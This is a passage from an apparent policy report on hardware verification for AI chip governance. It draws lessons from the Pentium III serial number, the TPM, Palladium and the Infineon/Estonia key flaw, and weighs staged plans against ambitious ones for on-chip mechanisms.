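The number was also of little use for security. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, pointed out that a website could not tell a real number from one made up by software on the computer. He compared the feature to the Clipper chip, because criminals would get around it while everyone else lost some privacy. He saw one good use for the number, tracing processors stolen in truck hijackings, but Intel had said it would not use it that way. American lawmakers now want to identify AI chips for a similar purpose.

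Buyers who suspected that more would follow were right. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* reported that Intel planned to establish each computer's identity in 1999 as a foundation for further security features in 2000.

By October 1999 the protest had faded and no state seemed to have banned the chip, according to The Register's *Whatever happened to… Intel's processor serial number?* (1999). Intel dropped the number from its next generation of processors anyway. In *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, McCullagh (2000) quotes an Intel source saying that the gains from the planned security features were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". The company also abandoned hardware support for digital certificates, which banks had wanted, so distrust of the serial number had spread to a more useful successor.

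In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), an Intel spokesman denied that pressure from privacy groups had caused the serial number's withdrawal, though he conceded "an element of negativity". Microsoft told the same publication that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Privacy pressure and lack of use probably both played a part. Intel might have put up with the bad publicity if customers had been using the number, but hardly anyone would miss it.

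### How the module records what a computer runs

When Intel dropped the serial number, it said new technologies would do the job better, including those of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq had founded this alliance in October 1999, and the Trusted Computing Group succeeded it in 2003. The alliance's main product was the specification for the TPM. *History of the TPM* dates the first widely deployed version to 2003.

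The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small processor with its own keys and a little protected memory. It attests to a computer's startup much as Nvidia's AI chips attest to their own startup.

1. From the first firmware up to the operating system, each piece of software sends the TPM a hash of the next piece before running it.
2. The TPM combines each new hash with the value already in one of its registers. If R is the register's value, m the new measurement and H the hash function, then R_new = H(R_old ‖ m), where ‖ means joining the two strings together.
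3. The computer keeps a list of the individual measurements in ordinary memory.
4. When an outside party asks for a report, the TPM signs the register values.
5. The outside party repeats the calculation in step 2 from the list, checks that the result matches the signed value, and decides whether it trusts the software on the list.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. If malware has altered the second of five startup components, the second measurement will be different, and so will the final value of the register, whatever the computer loads afterward. The malware could edit the list in ordinary memory, but the list would no longer match the signed value.

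The TPM can withhold a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, unless its registers hold the values to which the owner "sealed" that secret. It does not stop an altered computer from starting. The limited enforcement it does provide serves the owner, who chooses which secrets to seal.

The signature answered Schneier's objection to the serial number, since software could no longer simply invent a reply. But signing reports with the endorsement key, a permanent key each TPM gets at the factory, could have made the privacy problem worse, because that key would identify a computer more reliably than the serial number did. The designers therefore had the TPM sign reports with alias keys, which it creates only with the owner's authorization.

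In the first version, a company called a privacy certificate authority would check the endorsement key and vouch for the alias. Websites would see only aliases, but the authority would know which computer was behind each one, and it was unclear who would run such a service. After criticism from privacy groups and data protection authorities, version 1.2 added direct anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.

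On-chip governance could use the TPM's signed measurements but not its anonymity. A regulator looking for smuggled chips must know which chip sent a response, and an inspector who samples usage logs needs a register of serial numbers. AI chips would therefore lack one of the main protections that the TPM's designers offered to suspicious buyers.

Those protections did not convince everyone. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Dave Grawrock, who led the work on the specification, recalls that companies and governments expected the chip to do "bad things" and that his group spent a lot of time explaining it. China developed a rival module with its own cryptography.

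### What Palladium was to enforce

Microsoft made Palladium public in 2002 and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base the following year. It would have run existing programs in ordinary Windows and selected programs in a protected part of the PC, under a small separate kernel. Neither ordinary Windows nor a virus that had taken it over could have read the protected part's memory.

This required changes to processors, input devices and graphics hardware as well as a TPM, so that other software could not intercept keystrokes or fake what appeared on the screen. Intel planned to supply its part of these changes under the name LaGrande, which eWEEK (2002) expected to reach the market as soon as mid-2003, and AMD planned similar features. The digital rights group EFF (2003) noted that the TPM specification published by then covered only part of the combined design.

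A film company could have used Palladium to control copying. It would send a film's decryption key only after the customer's computer had attested that it was running an approved player on the protected side. The player would not make copies, and the hardware would prevent the customer from altering the player. An employer could have used the same method to send email that recipients could not forward. The approved program would contain the rule in each case, so the hardware would not need to recognize a film or an email.

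Critics objected that this hardware would restrict computer owners as well as protect them. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the approach "treacherous computing". A company could also use attestation to reject competitors' programs by having its servers refuse any computer that was not running its own software.

Intel tried to reassure people in September 2003 with a draft policy, *LaGrande Technology Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control*. LaGrande would be off unless the buyer asked for it. Owners could refuse attestation, including for individual transactions, and still use other features such as file encryption. They could also delete the alias keys they had created.

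Bechtold (2003), in *Intel LaGrande Policy Draft*, doubted that this amounted to a choice. If a service people depend on requires attestation, they can accept it or lose the service. EFF (2004) quotes the example of a newspaper reader who dislikes one site's privacy practices but can't read the same articles anywhere else. Earlier, in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) called Intel's practices useful but said they could not prevent abuse. Intel acknowledged in its draft that much would depend on other companies' software and hardware.

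EFF proposed a more radical remedy, called owner override, which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it attest to software it was not running. Websites could then no longer use attestation to dictate what software people use, and a company could still detect changes that a hacker had made to its machines. But the override would make attestation worthless to anyone who distrusts the owner, including a verifier of AI chips. The objection to Palladium was thus an objection to attestation that owners cannot falsify, which on-chip governance needs, and no privacy setting could resolve it.

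### From Palladium to disk encryption

In May 2004 Microsoft said it would revise the design because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for the protected side. A year later it planned to include only one feature of the design in its next version of Windows. This became BitLocker, which shipped with the business-oriented and most expensive editions of Windows Vista. BitLocker encrypts the disk and can have the TPM release the key only if the startup measurements are as expected, so a thief who removes the disk from a laptop cannot read it.

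Intel also scaled back its plans for LaGrande. According to LinuxSecurity, it decided to aim the technology at business users, made it easier to opt out, and dropped its plan to include it in every processor.

Microsoft never released Palladium in full, so nobody found a disastrous flaw in it. Critics probably contributed to its end, but Microsoft's stated reason was the work it would have required from other companies. Developers had to rewrite their programs before customers saw any benefit, and two years of hostile publicity probably made that work less attractive.

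Microsoft later offered some of Palladium's ideas to customers who wanted them. Windows 10 introduced Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an area isolated from the rest of Windows, and Microsoft began offering a service that lets organizations check the startup reports of their own computers. In both cases, the restriction benefits the machine's owner.

### Why the module survived

The TPM only reported which software had started and left others to judge the result. The processor serial number did even less but lasted only one generation of processors, so the TPM's limited role cannot fully explain why it survived.

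The TPM was also cheap, and several manufacturers sold it, whereas Clipper had only one supplier. Processor makers later built the same functions into their main chips, so PCs no longer needed a separate part. For many years the TPM was optional, and a PC worked as before if its owner left the TPM switched off.

Most importantly, it had a use that customers would pay for. Companies lose laptops and have to dispose of old disks. Dave Challener, another of the designers, remembers people putting hard drives through shredders to be sure the data was gone. If a disk is encrypted, deleting the key is enough and can take microseconds. In the Trusted Computing Group interview, he says of self-encrypting drives, "It saves money in a way that people understand."

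Remote attestation, which lets a TPM report to outside parties, was much less successful. Researchers found that it had not caught on as expected, and critics blamed privacy concerns and the work of managing the system. The TPM is therefore good evidence that a root of trust can last for decades if it is useful to its owners, but weaker evidence that owners will accept reports to outside parties, because few outside parties asked for reports during most of that time.

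Microsoft eventually made the module compulsory. New Windows 10 PCs had to include version 2.0 from July 2016, and Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires it. Many complaints came from owners of older PCs who could not upgrade, and the old fears of surveillance were less prominent. The module's makers had promoted it partly as a matter of choice, but it became a condition of using the world's most common desktop operating system. An operator who suspects that a voluntary reporting feature on AI chips will later become mandatory could reasonably cite this history, although the change took almost two decades.

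### The Infineon flaw

The TPM had a serious security failure before Windows 11 made it compulsory. In January 2017 researchers in the Czech Republic, Britain and Italy discovered that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak keys. An attacker with enough computing power could work out a chip's private key from its public key without touching the device, and could then forge its signatures. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to a software library that Infineon had used since at least 2012, in products that had passed demanding security certifications.

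The library was in TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu, and in identity cards, passports and the tokens that employees use to log in to company networks. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimated that a billion or more chips were. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing.

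Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) stressed that the error was in Infineon's firmware, not in the TPM standard. It could therefore be repaired without new chips, but the repair had several stages.

1. A Windows update detected the faulty TPMs and generated new keys in software as a temporary measure.
2. The owner installed new TPM firmware, if the computer's manufacturer had released it.
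3. The owner then replaced the keys that the TPM had generated earlier, service by service.

Owners could easily have missed the last stage, which was clearing the old keys. The new firmware made future keys strong but didn't fix existing ones, so a computer with fully updated firmware could still be using a key that an attacker could compute. Clearing the old keys was also risky, because an owner without a recovery plan could lose access to encrypted data. Microsoft had received no reports of attacks when it published its advice.

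The flaw also affected attestation. Microsoft warned organizations that, in one configuration of its checking service, they could not trust a vulnerable computer's report if someone had tampered with the computer. It advised them to install the new firmware and to have the service check the certificate of the TPM's endorsement key instead of an alias's certificate. Relying on this second key let them keep using the reports.

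### Estonia's identity cards

The stakes were higher for Estonia than for most PC owners because its people used identity cards to sign documents and log in to about 5,000 public and private services. Roughly 800,000 cards were vulnerable in a country of 1.3 million. Infineon had known about the flaw since February, but the Estonian authorities learned of it from the researchers on August 30. The Estonian Information System Authority later wrote that the expected warnings from vendors and international bodies had failed.

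The government first closed the public database of the cards' public keys, which an attacker would have needed. It kept online services running and went ahead with internet voting in the October local elections, according to e-Governance Academy's *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?*. Engineers prepared an update that switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography. The cards' firmware already supported it, so the government did not have to replace them all.

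The update came out on October 25. On November 3 the authorities suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, so holders could not sign documents or log in until they renewed the certificates. The cards remained valid for identification and travel. The Estonian Information System Authority acknowledged technical problems at the start of mass renewal in *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Another 18,000 cards were too old to update remotely, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*.

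| Date | Cards renewed so far |
|---|---|
| November 6, 2017 | 120,000 |
| Early December 2017 | 327,000 |
| March 28, 2018 | 471,000 |
| End of March 2018 | 494,000 |

People had renewed 471,000 cards, 339,000 from their own computers and 132,000 at police service points, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018). Renewals eventually covered 95% of the cards that people used electronically. On April 1 the government permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, about 30,000 of which had been used electronically in the previous year. The Authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw, according to its *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018).

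Older signatures also kept their value. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that legally binding signatures in Estonia carry a time stamp, so a signer could show that a signature was made before the flaw became known. A time stamp can't rule out that somebody had found the flaw earlier and kept it secret, which would worry a treaty partner more than it worried Estonian courts.

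Estonians kept using the system. In the 2019 parliamentary election, about 44% of voters voted online, up from about 31% in 2015. Some Estonians had hedged by signing up for a mobile-phone alternative, which gained 26,000 users in the months after the disclosure.

Suspending the cards' certificates was a large part of the response to the weak keys, though several other countries could only revoke theirs. A verifier could use suspension for AI chips by refusing reports signed with weak keys until operators renewed the keys, while the chips kept computing. Unlike a firmware update, suspension does not require a dishonest operator's cooperation, and an honest operator would lose little because it is reversible.

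Renewing keys would be harder for AI chips than for identity cards. Estonians whose cards could not be updated remotely could prove their identity in person at a police service point. If an AI chip's only factory key were weak, an attacker could impersonate the chip over a network, so an inspector would have to visit the data center to be sure the new key was going into the right hardware.

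## What the cases show about credibility after a flaw

Estonians kept using their identity cards after a serious flaw was found in them, while Intel dropped its processor serial number after one generation even though it had no comparable failure. The other cases are just as mixed.

| Case | What it claimed | What went wrong, or could | How it came to light, or would | Repair without new hardware | Trust afterward |
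|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's confidential computing | A genuine chip runs approved firmware and protects the customer's work | Researchers took keys from the Intel and AMD processors it relies on | The researchers published | No lasting fix | Cloud companies kept adopting it |
| Usage log (unbuilt) | A record of what a chip trained | Missed violations | An inspection, if at all | Future entries only | Untested |
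| Location check | A chip is not in a forbidden country | False accusations; forged replies | Complaints; investigations | Timing rules yes, stolen keys no | Untested; Nvidia will require it of foreign neoclouds |
| Nvidia's H20 | Nvidia said it had no tracking | No proven flaw; China feared American control | A Chinese regulator's accusation | Nothing to repair | Sales collapsed, partly for other reasons |
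| Firmware license (unbuilt) | A chip stops when its license runs out | Wrongful shutdown; forged licenses | Halts at once; forgery perhaps never | Mostly | Untested |
| Intel On Demand | Extra circuits work only with a license | No reported security flaw; customers resented paying | Customers complained | Not applicable | Intel dropped it |
| FlexHEG (unbuilt) | Chips cannot exceed an agreed cap | Uncounted work; deadlock among governments | Deadlock at once; uncounted work perhaps never | Rules yes, silicon and enclosure no | Untested |
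| Embedded off-switch (unbuilt) | A chip works only with permission | A stolen or lost signing key | Lost key at once; stolen key perhaps never | No | Untested |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Slower Ethereum mining, beyond users' power to undo | Nvidia released the wrong driver; miners later bypassed the limit | Public tests; advertising | New cards only | Sales held up; the press mocked the security claims |
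| Clipper | Private calls that police could still decrypt | Users could block police access | A researcher published | No | Already low; defunct by 1996 |
| Pentium III serial number | This is a particular processor | Buyers feared tracking | Privacy groups campaigned | Intel changed the default | Intel dropped it and related features |
| TPM | A record of startup software, and safe keys | Infineon's chips made weak keys | Researchers warned the maker | Yes, in several steps | Microsoft later made the TPM compulsory |
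| Estonia's identity cards | Proof of identity and valid signatures | The same weak keys | The same researchers | Yes, for most cards | Online voting grew |
| Palladium (never fully released) | Programs and data safe from the PC's owner | Critics feared control by software companies | Public debate | Not applicable | Mainly disk encryption survived |

Five of the shipped products had a serious security failure, but the TPM and the Estonian cards had the same one, so there were only four independent failures. That is too few to establish why some features lose trust for good, but enough to rule out some simple explanations.

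### Three explanations for lasting damage

In these cases, bigger claims about a feature did not consistently lead to bigger losses when it failed. Overconfident claims seem to damage the company's credibility more than the product's use. The press kept returning to Nvidia's assurance that nobody could hack its mining limiter, but the embarrassment did not noticeably hurt sales. Intel claimed almost nothing for its serial number, yet a more useful set of security features was lost along with it. Estonia's cards carried one of the largest claims in the table, since their signatures were legally binding, and they recovered.

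The power to stop working chips should also matter, because a mistake would disrupt operators' work immediately. The cases don't test this well, since no shipped product in the table had a flaw that halted large numbers of working machines. The closest event is Estonia's suspension of the certificates on 760,000 cards, but the government did that deliberately, explained why, and let people end the suspension by renewing their certificates. Clipper and the serial number both disappeared even though neither could stop a machine, so a feature can be abandoned without having that power. This is not evidence that halting machines would be harmless.

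Whether the flaw could be repaired explains the outcomes somewhat better. Infineon's flaw was repairable, and trust in the TPM and the cards survived, while Nvidia could not restore the limit on graphics cards already sold and Clipper's sealed chips could not be corrected at all. Two cases still fit poorly. Customers stayed with the processors that TEE.Fail affected, although nobody has repaired them. Intel changed the serial number's default setting within hours of the boycott, but the campaign against it continued.

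Usefulness to the owner fits more of the cases than any of these. The TPM protects a company's laptops, the Estonian card gives access to thousands of services, and confidential computing keeps a cloud company's staff away from a customer's data. Their users had a reason to install the repair or put up with the flaw. Clipper, the serial number and the mining limiter mainly served someone other than the owner.

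The products that kept their users' trust after a flaw are the ones least like a treaty inspection. This is discouraging for on-chip governance, whose verifier may have to treat the chip's owner as an opponent. A signed identity that also helps an operator detect tampered firmware would have some of the TPM's advantage. A cap on the operator's own training runs would offer it little obvious benefit except assurance that its rivals were under the same cap.

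### The flaws that nobody remembers

These cases overrepresent flaws that caused controversy. Clipper and Palladium are well documented because people fought over them, while a flawed feature that was patched and stayed in use leaves much less to write about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Presumably few of these became public controversies. The paper also mentions a graduate student who broke Intel's version of the TPM with a laptop in 2020, a year before Windows 11 made TPMs compulsory. Judging by such examples, most security flaws do little lasting harm to commercial trust.

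The iPhone is a counterexample to the explanation based on owners' interests. Its hardware stops owners from installing unauthorized apps, and people often bypassed that restriction in the early and mid-2010s. According to an assessment quoted by Baker and colleagues, publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. Apple kept the restriction even though many owners disliked it, strengthened it in response to attacks, and kept its customers, who wanted the phone for other reasons. Buyers of Nvidia's chips may be similarly tolerant as long as they have no good alternative.

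The cases are also biased in the other direction, because a violation that nobody discovers never becomes a case. Nearly all the evidence concerns customers, who can tolerate a flaw that affects one machine in a thousand, but a state that has given up part of its AI program in exchange for a rival's signed reports might not.

### What researchers advise

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, warned in 2024 against advocating hardware mechanisms prematurely. In 2026, Ansari extended a similar caution to legislation. He found that the mechanisms most necessary for a treaty tend to be the least mature, such as on-chip metering, proofs of training and hardware off-switches. The main exception is physical inspection, which states could begin now. He argues that a government that mandates the immature mechanisms as though they already existed will create rules nobody can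 enforce and lose credibility as a regulator. He would have it fund the research instead, and meanwhile regulate with tools that are ready or nearly ready, such as cloud companies' records and identity checks on their customers.

O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on an interdisciplinary workshop, treat chip licensing as a step governments might take later if the risks warrant it. The expert advice comes from fairly small groups. RAND's 2024 workshop on hardware mechanisms, written up in 2025, had 13 experts, and Baker and colleagues interviewed 18. These experts know the hardware well, but they have no more experience than anyone else with an AI treaty in which a chip's report turned out to be false.

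The staged plan that CNAS published in January 2024 tries to match each version of the hardware to the opponent it can withstand.

1. Manufacturers deliver an early license by firmware update to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling.
2. They make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.
3. Later generations become tamper-proof, or close to it, for operators who might attack the hardware openly.

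The US government would allow exports to riskier destinations as the chips' security improved. It would also pay outsiders to look for flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security features on chips already on sale.

CNAS's plan starts gradually, but its first step goes beyond reporting because an expired license stops the chip. The plan adds the license to exports that would have happened anyway, which limits the damage from missed violations. If smugglers defeat the license, the government is roughly where it would have been without it, but an honest customer whose chip stops by mistake is worse off.

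Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* applies the same thinking to export quotas. Companies in many countries could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips a year without a license. Burga proposed lowering this to 200 in the countries where smuggling seemed most likely, but keeping the limit at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule appeared, and throttling features could qualify ten months after it appeared. If the features then proved easy to defeat, smugglers could get no more chips than under the old quota, and the government could withdraw the certification.

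The US government has since said it would rescind the rule that set those quotas, but a regulator could use the same design elsewhere. Burga also warns that requiring security features on every exported chip could backfire if the features weren't ready. He makes an exception for location checks, which he considers well enough understood to require.

### Devices outside the chip

Verification could also start with separate equipment. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would record random samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors to measure power use. The operator would declare what work the chips had done. Analysts would then rerun parts of it on a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's scheme, and check whether the declared work accounts for the traffic and the power. If the chips used far more electricity than the declared work needed, they may also have been doing undeclared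 work.

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New on-chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. A verification device doesn't need to be as fast as an AI chip, so manufacturers could make it with older, simpler methods that both sides can inspect.

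A flaw in the device would also cost less to fix than a flaw in the chips. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If one device served every eight chips, at a hypothetical price of $2,000, replacing all the devices would cost $1 billion, and the operators would keep their chips.

The drawback is that an outside device has to infer what the chip is doing. Harack and colleagues think it is impractical to record all the traffic between chips in a tightly connected group, which may contain dozens or hundreds, so the taps would probably record only what enters and leaves the group. Methods for analyzing the recordings are unfinished. Operators would also worry that a tap was spying on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple open design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and limit how much data each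 one can send.

Taps and sensors would not find an undeclared data center. To find one, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onward and add interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. They count six largely independent layers of verification, one of them inside the chip. If two independent layers each missed 30% of violations, together they would miss 9%. A verifier who lost confidence in one would still have the other, so a single flaw would do less damage.

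### The closing window

Starting small may take more time than governments have. They can require features in nearly all advanced AI chips only while a few companies in allied countries make those chips. Ansari expects this advantage to shrink as chipmaking spreads and as training becomes more efficient and more dispersed. He estimates that it will end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

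He cites an estimate that developing the on-chip mechanisms and deploying them widely would take five and a half to eight years in total. Work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If governments spent two years trying out a minimal feature before starting on the ambitious one, they would finish between mid-2034 and the end of 2036. Even the fastest version of that schedule would miss the pessimistic date, and the slowest would leave no margin in the optimistic scenario.

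The dates are guesses about politics and industry and aren't precise to the year. The argument is also weaker against a small first deployment than against delaying research, because companies can sell chips with location checks while engineers elsewhere build and attack prototypes of a guarantee processor. The two-year delay arises only if the ambitious work waits for the results of the modest work.

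How fast a feature spreads once it is on sale depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. If installed computing power grows by a factor of g each year and no chips retire, the share held by chips sold after the start date is

share after t years = 1 − 1/g^t.

If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips with the feature provide 60% of it after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. This assumes steady growth and that every new chip has the feature, including those made in countries that reject it. If only 80% of the new computing power had it, the figures for the first two years would be 48% and 67%. Because these are shares of computing power, a newer chip counts for more than an older one.

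The growth rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate for new sales, which can grow at a different rate from the installed total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI puts the 2023 figure at roughly sixfold. The installed total would eventually grow at the same rate as sales if sales kept growing steadily, but the two rates can differ for years after a change of pace. If the installed total grew only 1.5-fold a year, new chips would make up 33% of it after one year and 56% after two.

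A late start leaves older chips in place without the feature, although it looks less serious when growth is fast, because new chips soon outweigh the old. With 2.5-fold annual growth, each year of delay leaves 2.5 times as much computing power without the feature. This may not bother an export regulator, because smugglers want the newest chips, but it would matter a good deal to a treaty partner, since a large cluster of older chips can still train a model that the treaty forbids.

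### Weighing a small start against a large one

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. The numbers here are invented. Let the value of a feature be

net value = benefit − (probability of a serious flaw × loss if there is one).

A minimal feature with a benefit of 2, a flaw probability of 0.5 and a loss of 1 scores 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. An ambitious feature with a benefit of 10, a loss of 12 and an unknown flaw probability p scores 10 − 12p, which is more than 1.5 if p is below about 0.71. With these numbers, the ambitious feature can be the better choice even if it is more likely than not to have a serious flaw.

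Fairly modest changes move that limit a long way.

| Change to the example | The ambitious feature wins if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Its loss rises from 12 to 17, because a flaw also discredits its successors | 0.50 |
| Its benefit falls from 10 to 5, because it arrives late | 0.29 |
| A flaw cancels the benefit of either feature, besides causing the loss | 0.43 |
| The minimal feature's loss rises from 1 to 3, because buyers see it as the start of wider controls | 0.79 |

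The history of hardware security suggests a high p. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained, and these devices are built solely for security. If a serious flaw is certain in both features, the minimal one scores 1 and the ambitious one −2. But many flaws cause far less than the full loss. In the formula, p should be the chance of a flaw that somebody exploits or that leads users to abandon the feature, and nobody has good data on that for AI chips.

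A government could also introduce the minimal feature first and the ambitious one later, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose the ambitious feature has a flaw probability of 0.6 if it comes first, for a score of 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. If experience with the minimal feature lowers that probability to 0.4, but the delay lowers the benefit to 8, the ambitious feature scores 8 − 4.8 = 3.2. Adding the minimal feature's score of 1.5 gives a total of 4.7, well above the 2.8 from starting with the ambitious feature.

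That total assumes the second step happens. If the chance of that is q, the staged approach is worth 1.5 + 3.2q, which beats going straight to the ambitious feature only if q is above about 0.41. q would be lower if the opportunity for the second step passed, or if the first version failed badly enough to put buyers off the next. The case for starting small is therefore much stronger when somebody has already paid for the next step and begun work on it.

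### Installing more than is switched on

CNAS suggests a compromise in which governments would require the larger set of features early but leave them dormant. A manufacturer could build in a meter and a license check, switch on only the signed identity, and claim nothing more. If governments later agreed on a cap, they would not have to wait years for new chips. With the growth assumed above, chips able to enforce the cap would provide 84% of computing power two years after they went on sale.

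A dormant license check may look like a backdoor to a foreign buyer. If the H20 had contained one, China's regulator could have pointed to it as evidence for its accusation.

Publishing the design would help, since a backdoor usually means something secret, but it would not prove that the feature was off. Harack and colleagues think it may be extremely difficult to show that an on-chip mechanism has no covert purpose. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

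Earlier dormant features had mixed receptions. PC owners tolerated TPMs that stayed off for years before Windows 11 required them. Intel's customers resented finding disabled circuits in processors they had paid for.

Designers could make a promise to leave a feature dormant easier to believe by limiting what the feature can do once activated. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement of research grants, contrasts flexible hardware, which could verify many kinds of activity, with mechanisms tailored to specific properties, which might be easier to build and more desirable. A dormant usage log is much less threatening than a dormant off-switch, because activating it cannot halt a data center. If an off-switch is unavoidable, activating it could require the signature of the buyer's own government, as FlexHEG's rules would if that government is an approver.

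Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, a license system in which the verifier would learn of every license but could not refuse any. A few designated chips belonging to the operator would approve all its licenses, and the verifier would monitor everything those chips sent and received. The operator would need to keep spare approving chips in a safe place, because an attacker who sabotaged the originals could cut off its licenses.

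Dormant features also have a largely technical weakness. Customers don't use them, so nobody finds their faults by accident, while an attacker can buy the chip and study it for years. Governments would probably switch the features on in a crisis, by which time a flaw in the silicon could already be in most of the world's AI hardware. The prizes CNAS proposes could cover dormant features too, if manufacturers gave researchers test chips with everything switched on. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for even the most serious hardware flaws, and that Nvidia had no standing rewards program.
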